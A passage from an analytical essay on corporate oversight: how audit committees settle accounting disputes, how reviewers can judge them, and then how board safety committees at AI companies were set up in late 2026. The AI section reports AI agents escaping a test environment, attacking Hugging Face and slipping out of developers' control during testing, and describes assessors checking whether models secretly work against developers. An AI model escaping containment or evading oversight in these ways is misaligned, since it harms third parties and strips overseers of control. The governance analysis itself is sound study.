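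More often, the finance director and the auditor compromise. They might agree to postpone $2 million of sales, half of what the auditor wanted, and give the committee a paper that shows sales of $8 million and records the auditor's agreement. The auditor must still report the alternative treatment, but can do so in one line that describes the matter as closed. By then the finance director may have shown the $8 million to the chief executive, and the earnings release may be in draft. A committee member who reopened the question would be overturning an agreement between the only two people in the room who had studied it.

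Wright, one of the researchers, distinguished between committees that mediate disputes and those that oversee them. A mediator hears both sides and can come up with its own answer, while an overseer, the role many committees preferred, mainly checks that the parties have found one.

Committees have good reasons to prefer overseeing to mediating. No rule makes auditors bring every disagreement to the committee, and part-time directors would soon run out of time if auditors did. Frequent mediation could also make disputes worse. If the finance director expects the committee to split the difference, she has a reason to insist on $10 million when she would have accepted $7 million. But Wright also worried that managers dislike raising issues in front of the committee, and that the committee could miss important disagreements.

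### Bypassed or anticipated

When the auditor and the finance director settle a dispute before the audit committee meets, they may be bypassing the committee. In that case, how much each concedes depends on what the other could do to them. The finance director can influence the auditor's fee and reappointment, and the auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion. Neither thinks much about the committee, which approves the settlement because it has no reason to object.

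Committee members gave Gendron and Bédard the other explanation, that these disputes are settled privately because of the committee's power. A finance director who expects the committee to side with the auditor gains nothing by holding out until the meeting.

However, the prospect of review only pushes a settlement toward the committee's likely decision. If everyone expects the committee to support the finance director, the auditor may concede sooner than he would with no committee. The members would be right that they had influenced the outcome, but their influence would have made the accounts worse.

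A good settlement may also have nothing to do with the committee. The PCAOB inspects the work of auditors of US public companies, and an auditor who fears an inspection may insist on postponing the full $4 million whatever the committee thinks. The American Accounting Association's summary mentions both PCAOB inspections and more engaged committees as areas where oversight has become stronger.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

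The auditor's files should show what each side first wanted. If the auditors gave up most of what they had asked for on items that affected executives' bonuses, and won only on small ones, it would be hard to believe that they expected the audit committee to be demanding. A single concession proves little, because the auditor may have been wrong about the maintenance contracts, or may have asked for $4 million to get $2 million.

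It would be more informative to see what happens when a tough new chair joins the committee while the finance director and the audit partner stay the same. If those two had been settling disputes with the committee in mind, the auditor should start to win more of them, even if no more reach the committee's meetings. If they had been bypassing the committee, the new chair should make little difference until he or she finds out and intervenes. Beck and Mauldin made a similar comparison of audit fees across companies and found that the committee's strength mattered. This gives some support to the members' view, but a finance director may fight much harder over reported profit than over audit fees.

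Researchers could also interview the auditor and the finance director separately about the same dispute and ask what each had expected the committee to do. If neither had thought about it, the committee's power did not settle the dispute. Researchers would need to ask soon afterwards, because after a smooth meeting people may come to believe that they had planned for it.

Accounting errors discovered later also provide evidence of how disputes were settled. Honest settlements will sometimes be wrong, but they should understate profit about as often as they overstate it. If the errors nearly always overstated profit, management was probably winning the disputes. Companies are more likely to discover and correct some kinds of error than others, so researchers would have to compare companies with strong and weak committees instead of just counting errors.

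Only three of the 20 studies of committees at work that Brennan and Kirwan reviewed were mainly about external auditing. For now, the way a company hires its auditor is probably the best guide to how it settles accounting disputes. If the finance director chose the audit firm and negotiated its fee, the auditor has little reason to think it is safe to appeal to the committee, so a year without disputes on the agenda should not reassure anyone. The members' explanation is much more believable if the committee once kept an auditor whom the finance director wanted to replace.

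## Judging whether a committee is doing the work

Observers can learn a good deal about how a company settles accounting disputes from how it hires its auditor, but disputes are only part of an audit committee's work. Judging the rest requires following many small decisions over at least a year, and the best evidence is inside the company.

Boards sometimes let outsiders assess them. The UK's corporate governance code recommends an externally run review of the board at least every three years. Only eight of the 100 companies in the *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) by the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK regulator, said they had used another method. In the United States, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Annual State of Board Evaluations in the U.S 2025* (2025) reports that the boards of S&P 500 companies are increasingly using third parties.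 A reviewer with such access could do much more than send the directors a questionnaire.

### Collecting the records

The reviewer should start by collecting a year of agendas (including drafts), papers, minutes and action lists, which record what people promised to do. It is hard to ask a good question about a meeting without knowing what the committee was considering. The reviewer should also ask for internal audit's list of serious findings and the log of complaints, which show what could have reached the committee but didn't.

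He then gives every agenda item its own row in a spreadsheet and follows it from the draft agenda to the last thing that happened to it. Five counts are worth making:

- Items the committee raised itself. The reviewer compares draft and final agendas, and counts an item only if a member asked for it and neither the law nor the annual calendar required it.
- Information requests and how they ended. The minutes and action lists should show whether each request produced evidence, a spoken assurance or nothing. Some requests vanish from the action list without an answer, and he should note those separately.
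- Proposals changed or refused. He compares management's paper with what the company finally did, and writes down what the change cost management.
- Alternatives shown. A paper counts if it contains another option that management could really have carried out or, for an estimate, a range of reasonable figures.
- Private sessions followed by action, such as an extra test or a revised paper within two months. The minutes may show only that the session took place, so he has to ask the chair and the auditor what came of it.

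Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach counted several of these in the Israeli minutes they studied. They could rarely tell whether a request mattered, but a reviewer inside the company can find out.

### Separate interviews

Next, the reviewer picks about five items from the spreadsheet and interviews committee members, auditors and executives about them, one person at a time. He chooses the items himself because members would choose the ones they handled best. Good choices are large estimates that affected bonuses, and matters that dropped off the agenda.

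He asks everyone the same questions: what they wanted at the start, what changed and why, and what would have happened if the committee had said no. He shows people the minutes only after they have answered, so that they don't repeat what the minutes say.

Committee members tend to give reassuring answers to general questions. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports on the US audit regulator's talks with more than 250 committee chairs in 2025. Ninety percent had discussed critical audit matters with their auditors, and most described the conversations as robust. A reviewer would ask a chair to pick one of those conversations and say what changed afterwards. The chairs also relied partly on informal talks with management to assess their auditors, so a reviewer would also ask where a member's good opinion of the auditor came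 from.

When a finance director and an audit committee member give conflicting accounts of the committee, the director's complaints about the work it caused her are better evidence of its power than the member's satisfaction.

### Two committees with eight meetings each

In an invented example, the reviewer studies the audit committees of a bottling company and a trucking company. Each committee met eight times, considered 64 agenda items and held a private session with the external auditor at every meeting.

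| Count for the year | Bottling company | Trucking company |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 8 | 8 |
| Items the committee raised itself | 2 | 7 |
| Information requests | 31 | 14 |
| Requests that produced evidence | 6 | 12 |
| Proposals put to the committee for decision | 20 | 20 |
| Proposals with a real alternative | 1 | 6 |
| Proposals changed or refused | 3 | 2 |
| Private sessions | 8 | 8 |
| Private sessions followed by action | 0 | 3 |
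| Serious internal audit findings that reached the committee | 5 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The bottling company's committee made more than twice as many requests and changed more proposals, but those counts alone are a poor reason to prefer it. Of its 31 requests, 25 ended with a spoken assurance or nothing at all. Two of the three changes were to the wording of an earnings release, and the third stopped the auditor from taking a $40,000 consulting job.

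Both managements proposed the same accounting change. Each company had just bought $400 million of equipment and had always spread the cost of such equipment evenly over eight years, which would come to $50 million a year for this purchase. Management wanted to use ten years instead, which would reduce the yearly cost to $40 million and raise profit before tax by $10 million.

At the bottling company, members asked four questions, including whether competitors used ten years and whether the auditor was comfortable. The finance director answered them all on the spot, and the committee approved the change. At the trucking company, one member asked how long the old trucks had lasted. Nobody in the room knew, so the committee postponed the decision. Internal audit looked up the last 200 trucks the company had retired and found they had lasted a little under eight years on average. The committee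 then refused the change.

The bottling company's committee may have been right to approve the change, because the new machines may well run for ten years. But no member had seen evidence of that, and the committee would probably have approved the change just as readily if the machines wore out in six.

The other change to a proposal at the trucking company began in a private session, where the auditor said that one region was slow to report accidents. The committee asked for the missing claims, and management raised its estimate of what they would cost.

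Members at the bottling company told the reviewer that the chair did the real challenging in calls with the finance director. The reviewer asked the two separately, and neither could name a figure that had changed. The reviewer also found no draft that differed from the final paper. At the trucking company, the auditor and the finance director, who was still irritated, gave matching accounts of the argument about the trucks.

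The reviewer could reasonably call the trucking company's committee substantive on the decisions he examined. The bottling company's approval of the ten-year life was ceremonial, because the committee members knew too little to be realistically able to refuse. Results from real committees would be more mixed. Beasley and colleagues found both substantive and ceremonial oversight in every area they studied, so a reviewer should report on each subject separately rather than combine the counts into a score.

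### No number separates good committees from bad ones

No one has validated a threshold for any of these counts. Nobody knows whether a sound committee changes one proposal in ten or one in fifty, or how many of its requests should produce evidence. The PCAOB states that it does not set standards for how audit committees behave, so a reviewer can't get a threshold from the regulator either.

*How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, by Weickgenannt and colleagues, is the closest thing to a guide. It gives examples of substantive and ceremonial practices, which can help a reviewer classify what a committee does. It does not show that a company with many substantive practices will have fewer false accounts.

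To validate a threshold, researchers would need to test whether the counts predicted errors, using several years of internal records from many companies, collected before anyone knew which accounts were wrong. Few companies would hand over such records, and serious misstatements are rare enough that the sample would have to be very large. For now, a reviewer can compare a committee's work with its work in earlier years, and describe its largest decisions in enough detail for readers to disagree with the reviewer's judgment.

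### What outsiders can learn

Investors cannot do any of this. They have only the committee's charter, its published report and the number of meetings it held, which is a poor measure of diligence.

A charter lists the subjects a committee is responsible for, and a gap in it can be important, as shareholders alleged at Boeing. But charters are a weak guide to what a committee does. *Imitation without Intention* (Cunningham, Stein and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2016 study which concluded that voluntarily published charters may serve mainly for "front-stage impression management". It also cites a 1997 survey in which members' accounts of their activities did not match their companies' disclosures.

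Mismatches can also make a committee look worse than it is. *Making Audit Committee Disclosure More Transparent Requires Investor Feedback* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), by the same researchers, reports that committees often take several years to disclose a new duty. Some members told the researchers they preferred to wait and see how serious the risk became, or whether it would remain the committee's responsibility. A committee that doesn't mention cybersecurity in its disclosures might therefore have been working on it for two years.

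The audit committee's annual report appears in the proxy statement, the document a US company sends shareholders before they vote. The report has to include only a few statements: that the committee discussed the audited accounts with management, discussed certain required matters with the auditor, received the auditor's letter on independence, and recommended that the accounts go into the company's annual report. Both of our invented committees could truthfully make all of these statements.

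To find out why so few committees say more, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 30 committee members from 29 US companies, five people who prepare the disclosures, and 14 investors and others who advise them. Thirteen of the companies disclosed only the minimum. Fourteen went further, but mostly copied their peers or wording recommended by the Center for Audit Quality and the large accounting firms. The other two wrote something specific to their own committee because they had learned what investors wanted.

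Everyone agreed that management writes the first draft. The committee approves the final text, but just over half of the members said they suggested changes during the year. One person who prepares disclosures said they never wanted to be the first to say something, but that it was probably worth including if 80 percent of large companies said it.

About half the committee members worried that detailed reports would help people sue them, and one called such detail a "roadmap for litigation". The people who prepare the reports were less worried, as long as the reports were accurate. Investors thought more detail could protect directors by showing when a failure was not their fault. Most members had never heard from an investor about these reports and assumed that investors were satisfied, but the investors said they had too little information to start a conversation.

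The two exceptions show what can break this circle. One chair learned at a conference that investors did not want to guess what the committee did, and expanded its disclosures from two paragraphs to two and a half pages. The other chair's committee began to describe the risks it had focused on each year and how it had responded, for example by meeting certain managers.

Investors said they could not tell substantive from symbolic oversight from what companies now publish. The researchers deliberately chose a varied group of companies, so 2 in 29 is not an estimate of the share of all committees that write usefully about themselves.

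Research based on the reports themselves has produced mixed results. According to Cunningham and colleagues' review, one study found that companies which disclosed a committee role in choosing the audit partner had fewer restatements after the partner changed, but another found that banks disclosed more about their committees when they managed their earnings more. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that fuller disclosure is mostly imitation and hesitate to read it as a sign of quality. This seems right for an investor judging one company, but fuller disclosure could still be linked to better oversight across many companies, because careful companies may also be more careful about copying good practice. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that standard wording does not imply a weak committee, since most of the members they met seemed to take their duties seriously.

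The newest survey of US disclosures finds little movement. The Center for Audit Quality's *Annual Audit Committee Disclosure Barometer Reveals Stagnation in Key Disclosure Areas* (2025) covers the S&P 1500 and gives these figures for S&P 500 companies:

- 90 percent published a matrix of directors' skills, up from 85 percent a year earlier;
- 50 percent discussed what they considered in appointing or keeping the auditor, the same as before;
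- 38 percent disclosed an annual evaluation of the auditor, down from 39 percent;
- 16 percent gave factors behind the choice of audit partner, down from 17 percent.

Disclosure is most common where the facts are easy to state. Accounting Today reports that 75 percent of companies disclosed the length of the auditor's tenure. The contrast with harder disclosures is clearest in the choice of audit partner. The Center's *Closing the Transparency Gap* (2025) reports that 53 percent of companies disclose that the committee has a role in the choice, more than three times the share that disclose any of the factors considered. A committee could claim such a role even if it only met management's candidate.

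The survey is more useful on who is responsible for what, so an investor can at least learn whom to ask. *Audit Committee Oversight* (Morrison, 2025) reports that 64 percent of S&P 500 companies and 53 percent of the smallest companies in the S&P 1500 now say their audit committee oversees cybersecurity risk.

### Saying what the committee did

UK companies have had different advice since the FRC's *Reporting of Audit Committees* (2013), which set out what 19 companies and 26 investors thought a useful report would contain. Its best-known line is "Say what you did (not just what you do)". A sentence such as "the committee reviews significant estimates" describes a standing duty, so a company can reprint it every year. The trucking company could instead write that its committee compared the proposed ten-year life with the age of 200 retired trucks and kept the eight-year life. That sentence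 describes one decision in one year, and it would be false if the committee had done nothing.

The investors also wanted to know the size of each issue, the assumptions behind it, the range of figures the committee considered, what members had debated, and where they got their assurance. An inside reviewer would record similar things. US reports have disclosed much less. Board Agenda's *US audit committees could do better on disclosures* (2019) reported that no S&P 500 committee disclosed that it and its auditor had discussed the significant areas that needed attention.

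Twelve years later the UK regulator is still repeating its advice. Board Agenda's *Regulators call for better corporate culture reporting* (2025) describes one of the regulator's podcasts, in which a staff member said the regulator wanted to read about boards' decisions and their effects rather than "just a list of policies and procedures". In the 2025 review, 65 of the 100 companies said the audit committee had reviewed how well internal audit worked, and 42 of those gave some detail of how it had done so. Most companies that mentioned the regulator's standard for overseeing external audits said only that they complied with it.

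Investors can learn things from a specific report that its writers may not have meant to emphasize. The FRC praises the drugmaker AstraZeneca for describing how it chose an auditor without considering the fee. AstraZeneca invited six firms, but only two were able and willing to bid, so its committee had much less choice than the invitation list suggests. The FRC also praises Hollywood Bowl, which runs bowling centers, for explaining how its committee assessed the auditor. The committee discussed a report containing management's conclusion that the audit had been effective, and agreed after also drawing on its own observations. Management therefore helped to assess the firm that checks its accounts, which an investor could not have learned from a statement that the committee evaluates the auditor every year.

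Outsiders can therefore find some evidence of real work in a good report, but they can conclude very little from a dull one. It helps to compare two years' reports. Unchanged text probably describes the committee's duties, and the new sentences are the ones to ask about at the annual meeting.

### Trimmed minutes

Inside access solves only part of the problem, because people shape records that they know others may read. Company lawyers may cut an argument about the useful lives of trucks down to "the committee discussed depreciation". The reviewer would then count too few requests and refusals, especially at companies with cautious lawyers. Lawyers can also exaggerate the committee's work by adding phrases such as "after extensive discussion" to show that directors were diligent.

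The best defence is to rely on documents people wrote to get work done. Internal audit needed written instructions to look up 200 trucks. The finance director's staff had to produce a second version of the paper, and the auditor probably kept notes of what the committee asked for. If the minutes don't cover an item, the reviewer should mark it "no record" and ask about it, because a gap in the minutes doesn't mean the committee said nothing.

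### Calm years

A committee may refuse nothing because management proposed nothing worth refusing. Even when it does face serious proposals, one year without changes should hardly alter our opinion of it. Suppose that six proposals a year are serious enough to test a committee, that a careful committee changes one in ten of them, and that a docile one changes one in a hundred. If the decisions are independent, the careful committee has a 53 percent chance (0.9^6) of going a whole year without changing any, and the docile committee has a 94 percent chance.

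Over five years, with 30 such proposals, the careful committee's chance of changing nothing falls to 4 percent, while the docile committee's is still 74 percent. The reviewer should therefore count refusals over about five years, even if he studies everything else for only one. He should also look at the hardest decision in those five years.

The rates in this example are guesses. A careful committee's rate may fall over time as managers learn to bring better proposals, so the reviewer can ask the finance director's staff which proposals they dropped or rewrote before the committee saw them, and check the drafts.

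### Staged numbers

Once a company publishes a count, its staff can produce that count without the committee doing the work. The company secretary can ask the chair to "raise" an item that management wanted on the agenda anyway. Management can add a hopeless second option to every paper, or include a small proposal for the committee to refuse. The wording of reports is even easier to fake, because any company can replace "reviewed" with "examined".

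A reviewer can make staging harder by choosing which items to trace only after the year has ended, and by choosing different kinds each time. He should also give most weight to events in which management gave something up, since few finance directors would give up $10 million of profit to make the audit committee look independent. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, so it would help if the full board hired the reviewer for a single review and kept the finance director and the committee's chair out of the choice.

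The best defence against a false account in a committee's published report is a reader who knows what happened. UK auditing standards require the external auditor to state publicly if the report does not properly address matters that the auditor raised with the committee. An auditor who depends on management's goodwill may hesitate to do this. But a committee that invents a debate about the useful lives of its trucks would have to expect the auditor, who was probably at the meeting, to read the false account.

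## Board safety committees at AI companies in late 2026

Decades of laws, listing rules and scandals have shaped audit committees. Committees that oversee the safety of AI models are only a few years old, and outsiders know even less about what happens in their meetings. In September 2026 the leaders of six technology companies promised that each company would have such a committee.

### The White House Accord

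Six AI executives made the promise when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Several of their companies had recently disclosed that AI models under test had reached outside computer systems without permission. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

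Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as self-regulation. The signatories acknowledged that it might one day make sense to make their commitments law. Until then, a company that never sets up its safety committee breaks only a promise, whereas a listed company without an independent audit committee is delisted.

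The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which closely follow those used for financial reporting. "Alignment" here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

| Layer in the accord | Counterpart in financial reporting | A difference |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems | Internal controls | The companies will develop the standards themselves |
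| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Internal audit | The team must also make sure that problems get fixed |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | External auditor | The evaluator judges the controls, while a financial auditor also gives an opinion on the accounts |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them | Audit committee | The committee has no stated power to hire the evaluator |

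The listing rules mostly ask an audit committee to "review" and "discuss", whereas the accord asks the safety committee to ensure that the company fixes reported problems. But the Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets an audit committee appoint and pay the external auditor, settle the auditor's disputes with management, and hire advisers at the company's expense. The commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) give the safety committee none of these powers, nor any power to delay a model. They also use the word "independent" without defining it.

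The companies agreed to "designate" a committee, which seems to let them assign the work to an existing one. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are all publicly listed, so each has an audit committee that could do it. This would be quick, and the directors would know how to deal with auditors. But audit committees already have full agendas, and safety could get too little attention, as shareholders alleged happened at Boeing.

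The third layer may be the hardest to copy. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against published rules that the company did not write. If an evaluator finds that a company's monitoring misses one dangerous action in fifty, the committee has no published rule for judging whether that is acceptable.

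Within a day of the signing, when the commitments had changed nothing inside the companies, Zuckerberg said they should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended. The accord offered the public much the same comfort that Spira thought audit committees gave investors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI already had a board safety committee when Brockman signed. OpenAI (2024) announced the committee in May 2024 with the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, so he was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced that the committee would become independent. Altman left, and Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair.

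The committee gained a firmer legal footing in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public mission as well as profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose board the committee belongs to, kept control of this company and can appoint and remove all its directors. OpenAI agreed to conditions in a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). It also made commitments to Delaware, including advance notice of significant changes in the company's governance (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that has scrutinized the restructuring, counts 20 concessions to the two states. It considers the most important to be the requirement that directors of the new company consider only OpenAI's mission when they make decisions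 about safety and security.

Under the California agreement, the committee can require OpenAI to change its safety procedures and can halt the release of a model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is significant because management could otherwise avoid a halt by setting lenient thresholds. To use it, though, the committee needs to know about a danger that the thresholds do not cover.

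Kolter described the powers more mildly. In an interview in The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, he said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", and that the agreements largely confirmed authority it already had. If so, their main effect was probably to make the committee harder to weaken, since OpenAI would have to break a commitment to a state official to do so.

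The committee had four members at the time of the interview, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can attend every meeting of the commercial company's board and see the information it receives about AI safety. Many other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

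Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the committee in September 2026. He is also a non-voting observer on the commercial board and worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. An audit committee would treat a former employee with some caution, but Christiano seems an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a docile member. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He subjectively estimated that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years. He also wrote that the world should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

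### Who decides on a release

The committee is difficult to assess by that standard. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends the safeguards a model needs. Management can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board committee oversees those decisions. According to Stokel-Walker, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release.

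In Fama and Jensen's terms, the chief executive ratifies the release and the committee monitors him, with the power to step in. This veto is weaker than a requirement that the committee approve releases, because a release goes ahead unless the committee objects, and the committee can object only to what it hears about in time. A diligent committee could make up for this by demanding early notice of every release.

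OpenAI described the process again on November 18, 2026. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions have to reach either body. OpenAI's internal rules could be stricter than its blog post, but an outsider cannot tell from that sentence whether the committee sees every major model before release.

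The most serious known incident also happened before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (models that can carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the attack. The committee might have prevented it through its power over safety procedures, if it had known that the test environment was weak and had insisted on changes. But OpenAI said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, so management could not have warned the committee while the attack was under way.

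Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. The public therefore lacks the most useful single fact for judging whether the committee could refuse a release. His silence is not evidence that the committee had never done so, since audit committees rarely publish their refusals either, and a company might reasonably keep quiet about a dangerous model.

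OpenAI has since held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and paused some training. These decisions are better evidence of caution than a policy document, because OpenAI had to give something up. They are weaker evidence of the committee's influence. The committee may have insisted on the delay, or executives may have expected it to object, but executives may also have acted for unrelated reasons, such as fear of another public incident. The earlier drafts and messages would be more informative than the outcome, as they are when a finance director and an auditor settle a disagreement privately.

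Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode and a frequent critic of OpenAI, told the Associated Press in the same month as Kolter's interview that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Four or five part-time directors cannot run tests on a model themselves, so without their own staff or advisers they depend on the people whose work they oversee.

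### When OpenAI's board refused

An earlier OpenAI board overruled management by dismissing Sam Altman, its chief executive, on November 17, 2023. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board.

Stokel-Walker notes that the causes are still disputed, and that an independent review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. But the directors' own complaint was about information. A board that doubts what its chief executive tells it cannot judge his products well, whether or not the quarrel was about safety.

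The episode is poor evidence about the present committee, which did not yet exist, but it shows that a legal power to refuse may not last if employees and investors side with management. Halting one model is a smaller step than firing a chief executive and might provoke less resistance. But a release can be worth a lot of money, and many employees own shares or hope to.

### Anthropic at its listing

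Anthropic puts more weight on who appoints its directors. It went public on November 19, 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

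Chief executives often still influence who joins a board. This arrangement limits that influence because people outside the company choose most of the directors. However, the founders helped choose the first trustees, so they may still have indirect influence. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five trustees was "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

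It is less clear what these directors decide. Stokel-Walker could not readily tell from Anthropic's prospectus who has the final say on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model, and Frazier said he did not think he had seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Anthropic may have such a rule in an internal document, and any company's board can ask to see a decision before management carries it out. But a prospectus is meant to disclose the risks of buying the shares, and Reuters reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors might reasonably have expected to learn who would decide when to take such a risk.

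OpenAI has a named committee with a defined power to stop a release, but many of the board's directors also oversee the business that profits from releases. Anthropic's trustees can choose directors without asking the founders, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a release planned for the following week. A committee at Anthropic with the same power to halt releases would combine the better parts of both arrangements, provided that directors chosen by the trust held most of its seats.

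### Three researchers write to the committee

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express reports that they then published an open letter to the company's directors, the Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. The researchers asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor advanced models. They wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that employees no longer knew what they could discuss with outside experts.

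OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on October 9. They said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that there was a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

The researchers disputed this. Wang said OpenAI had told her it was firing her for having access to an executive's email inbox. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Korbak had talked to outside safety evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and believed the company's policies allowed it. Balesni's work on monitoring also involved outsiders, and according to the letter, directors and executives had supported it.

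Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the investigation and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. The dispute still matters for how the committee gets its information. If directors did support Balesni's work, at least one safety researcher could reach the board without relying only on his managers. But internal auditors faced pressure to soften their findings even when they had a formal right to report to the audit committee. Researchers who have just seen three colleagues dismissed may be slower to contact a director, even if OpenAI had good reasons for every dismissal.

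The committee would learn more by conducting its own investigation, as an audit committee can with complaints about accounting. It could hire a lawyer to interview the three researchers and some of their former colleagues, then tell employees plainly which concerns they may bring to it.

### The dispute over outside assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work supported its commitments under the accord. These assessors are therefore an early example of the accord's third layer.

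Each has a different task. thezvi, a newsletter on AI, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for its results.
- Transluce will spend about six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
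- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Critics compared these terms with Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, as saying that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance may contact Apollo, but Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) The three dismissed researchers also objected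 that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some terms do protect the assessors. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo may say so. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols on disputes and conflicts of interest.

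These are better terms than outsiders usually get, and OpenAI accepted them though no law required it to. But they fall well short of employee-level access, and the gap matters most for problems OpenAI does not know to look for. An assessor who can speak only to approved staff is unlikely to meet the engineer who noticed something odd and told nobody. According to thezvi, none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check close to what the accord's third layer describes.

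Time is also a limit. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones treats this as a weakness of the study, though the researchers disclosed it themselves. A four-month stay should allow more careful work.

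The assessors' value to the board committee depends on who they work for. If the Safety and Security Committee approved their scope and heard any complaint about refused access, they could be a strong independent source of information. If executives made those decisions instead, the committee would receive reports on subjects that management chose. The dispute over access would then resemble the hiring of external auditors, where finance directors often keep much of the influence.

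### California goes to court

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who had negotiated the committee's powers, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial arm on the day OpenAI announced the assessors. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of putting growth ahead of safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack.

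No court has tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI developer had found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack.

According to Basu, The New York Times had separately reported in September that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If nobody passed those warnings to the Safety and Security Committee, it was in much the same position as WorldCom's directors. If the committee received them and accepted reassurances, it was closer to Enron's audit committee. The committee's papers for the first half of 2026 would probably show which happened, and the state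 may be able to obtain them through the lawsuit.

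## How a required AI safety committee could fail in the same ways

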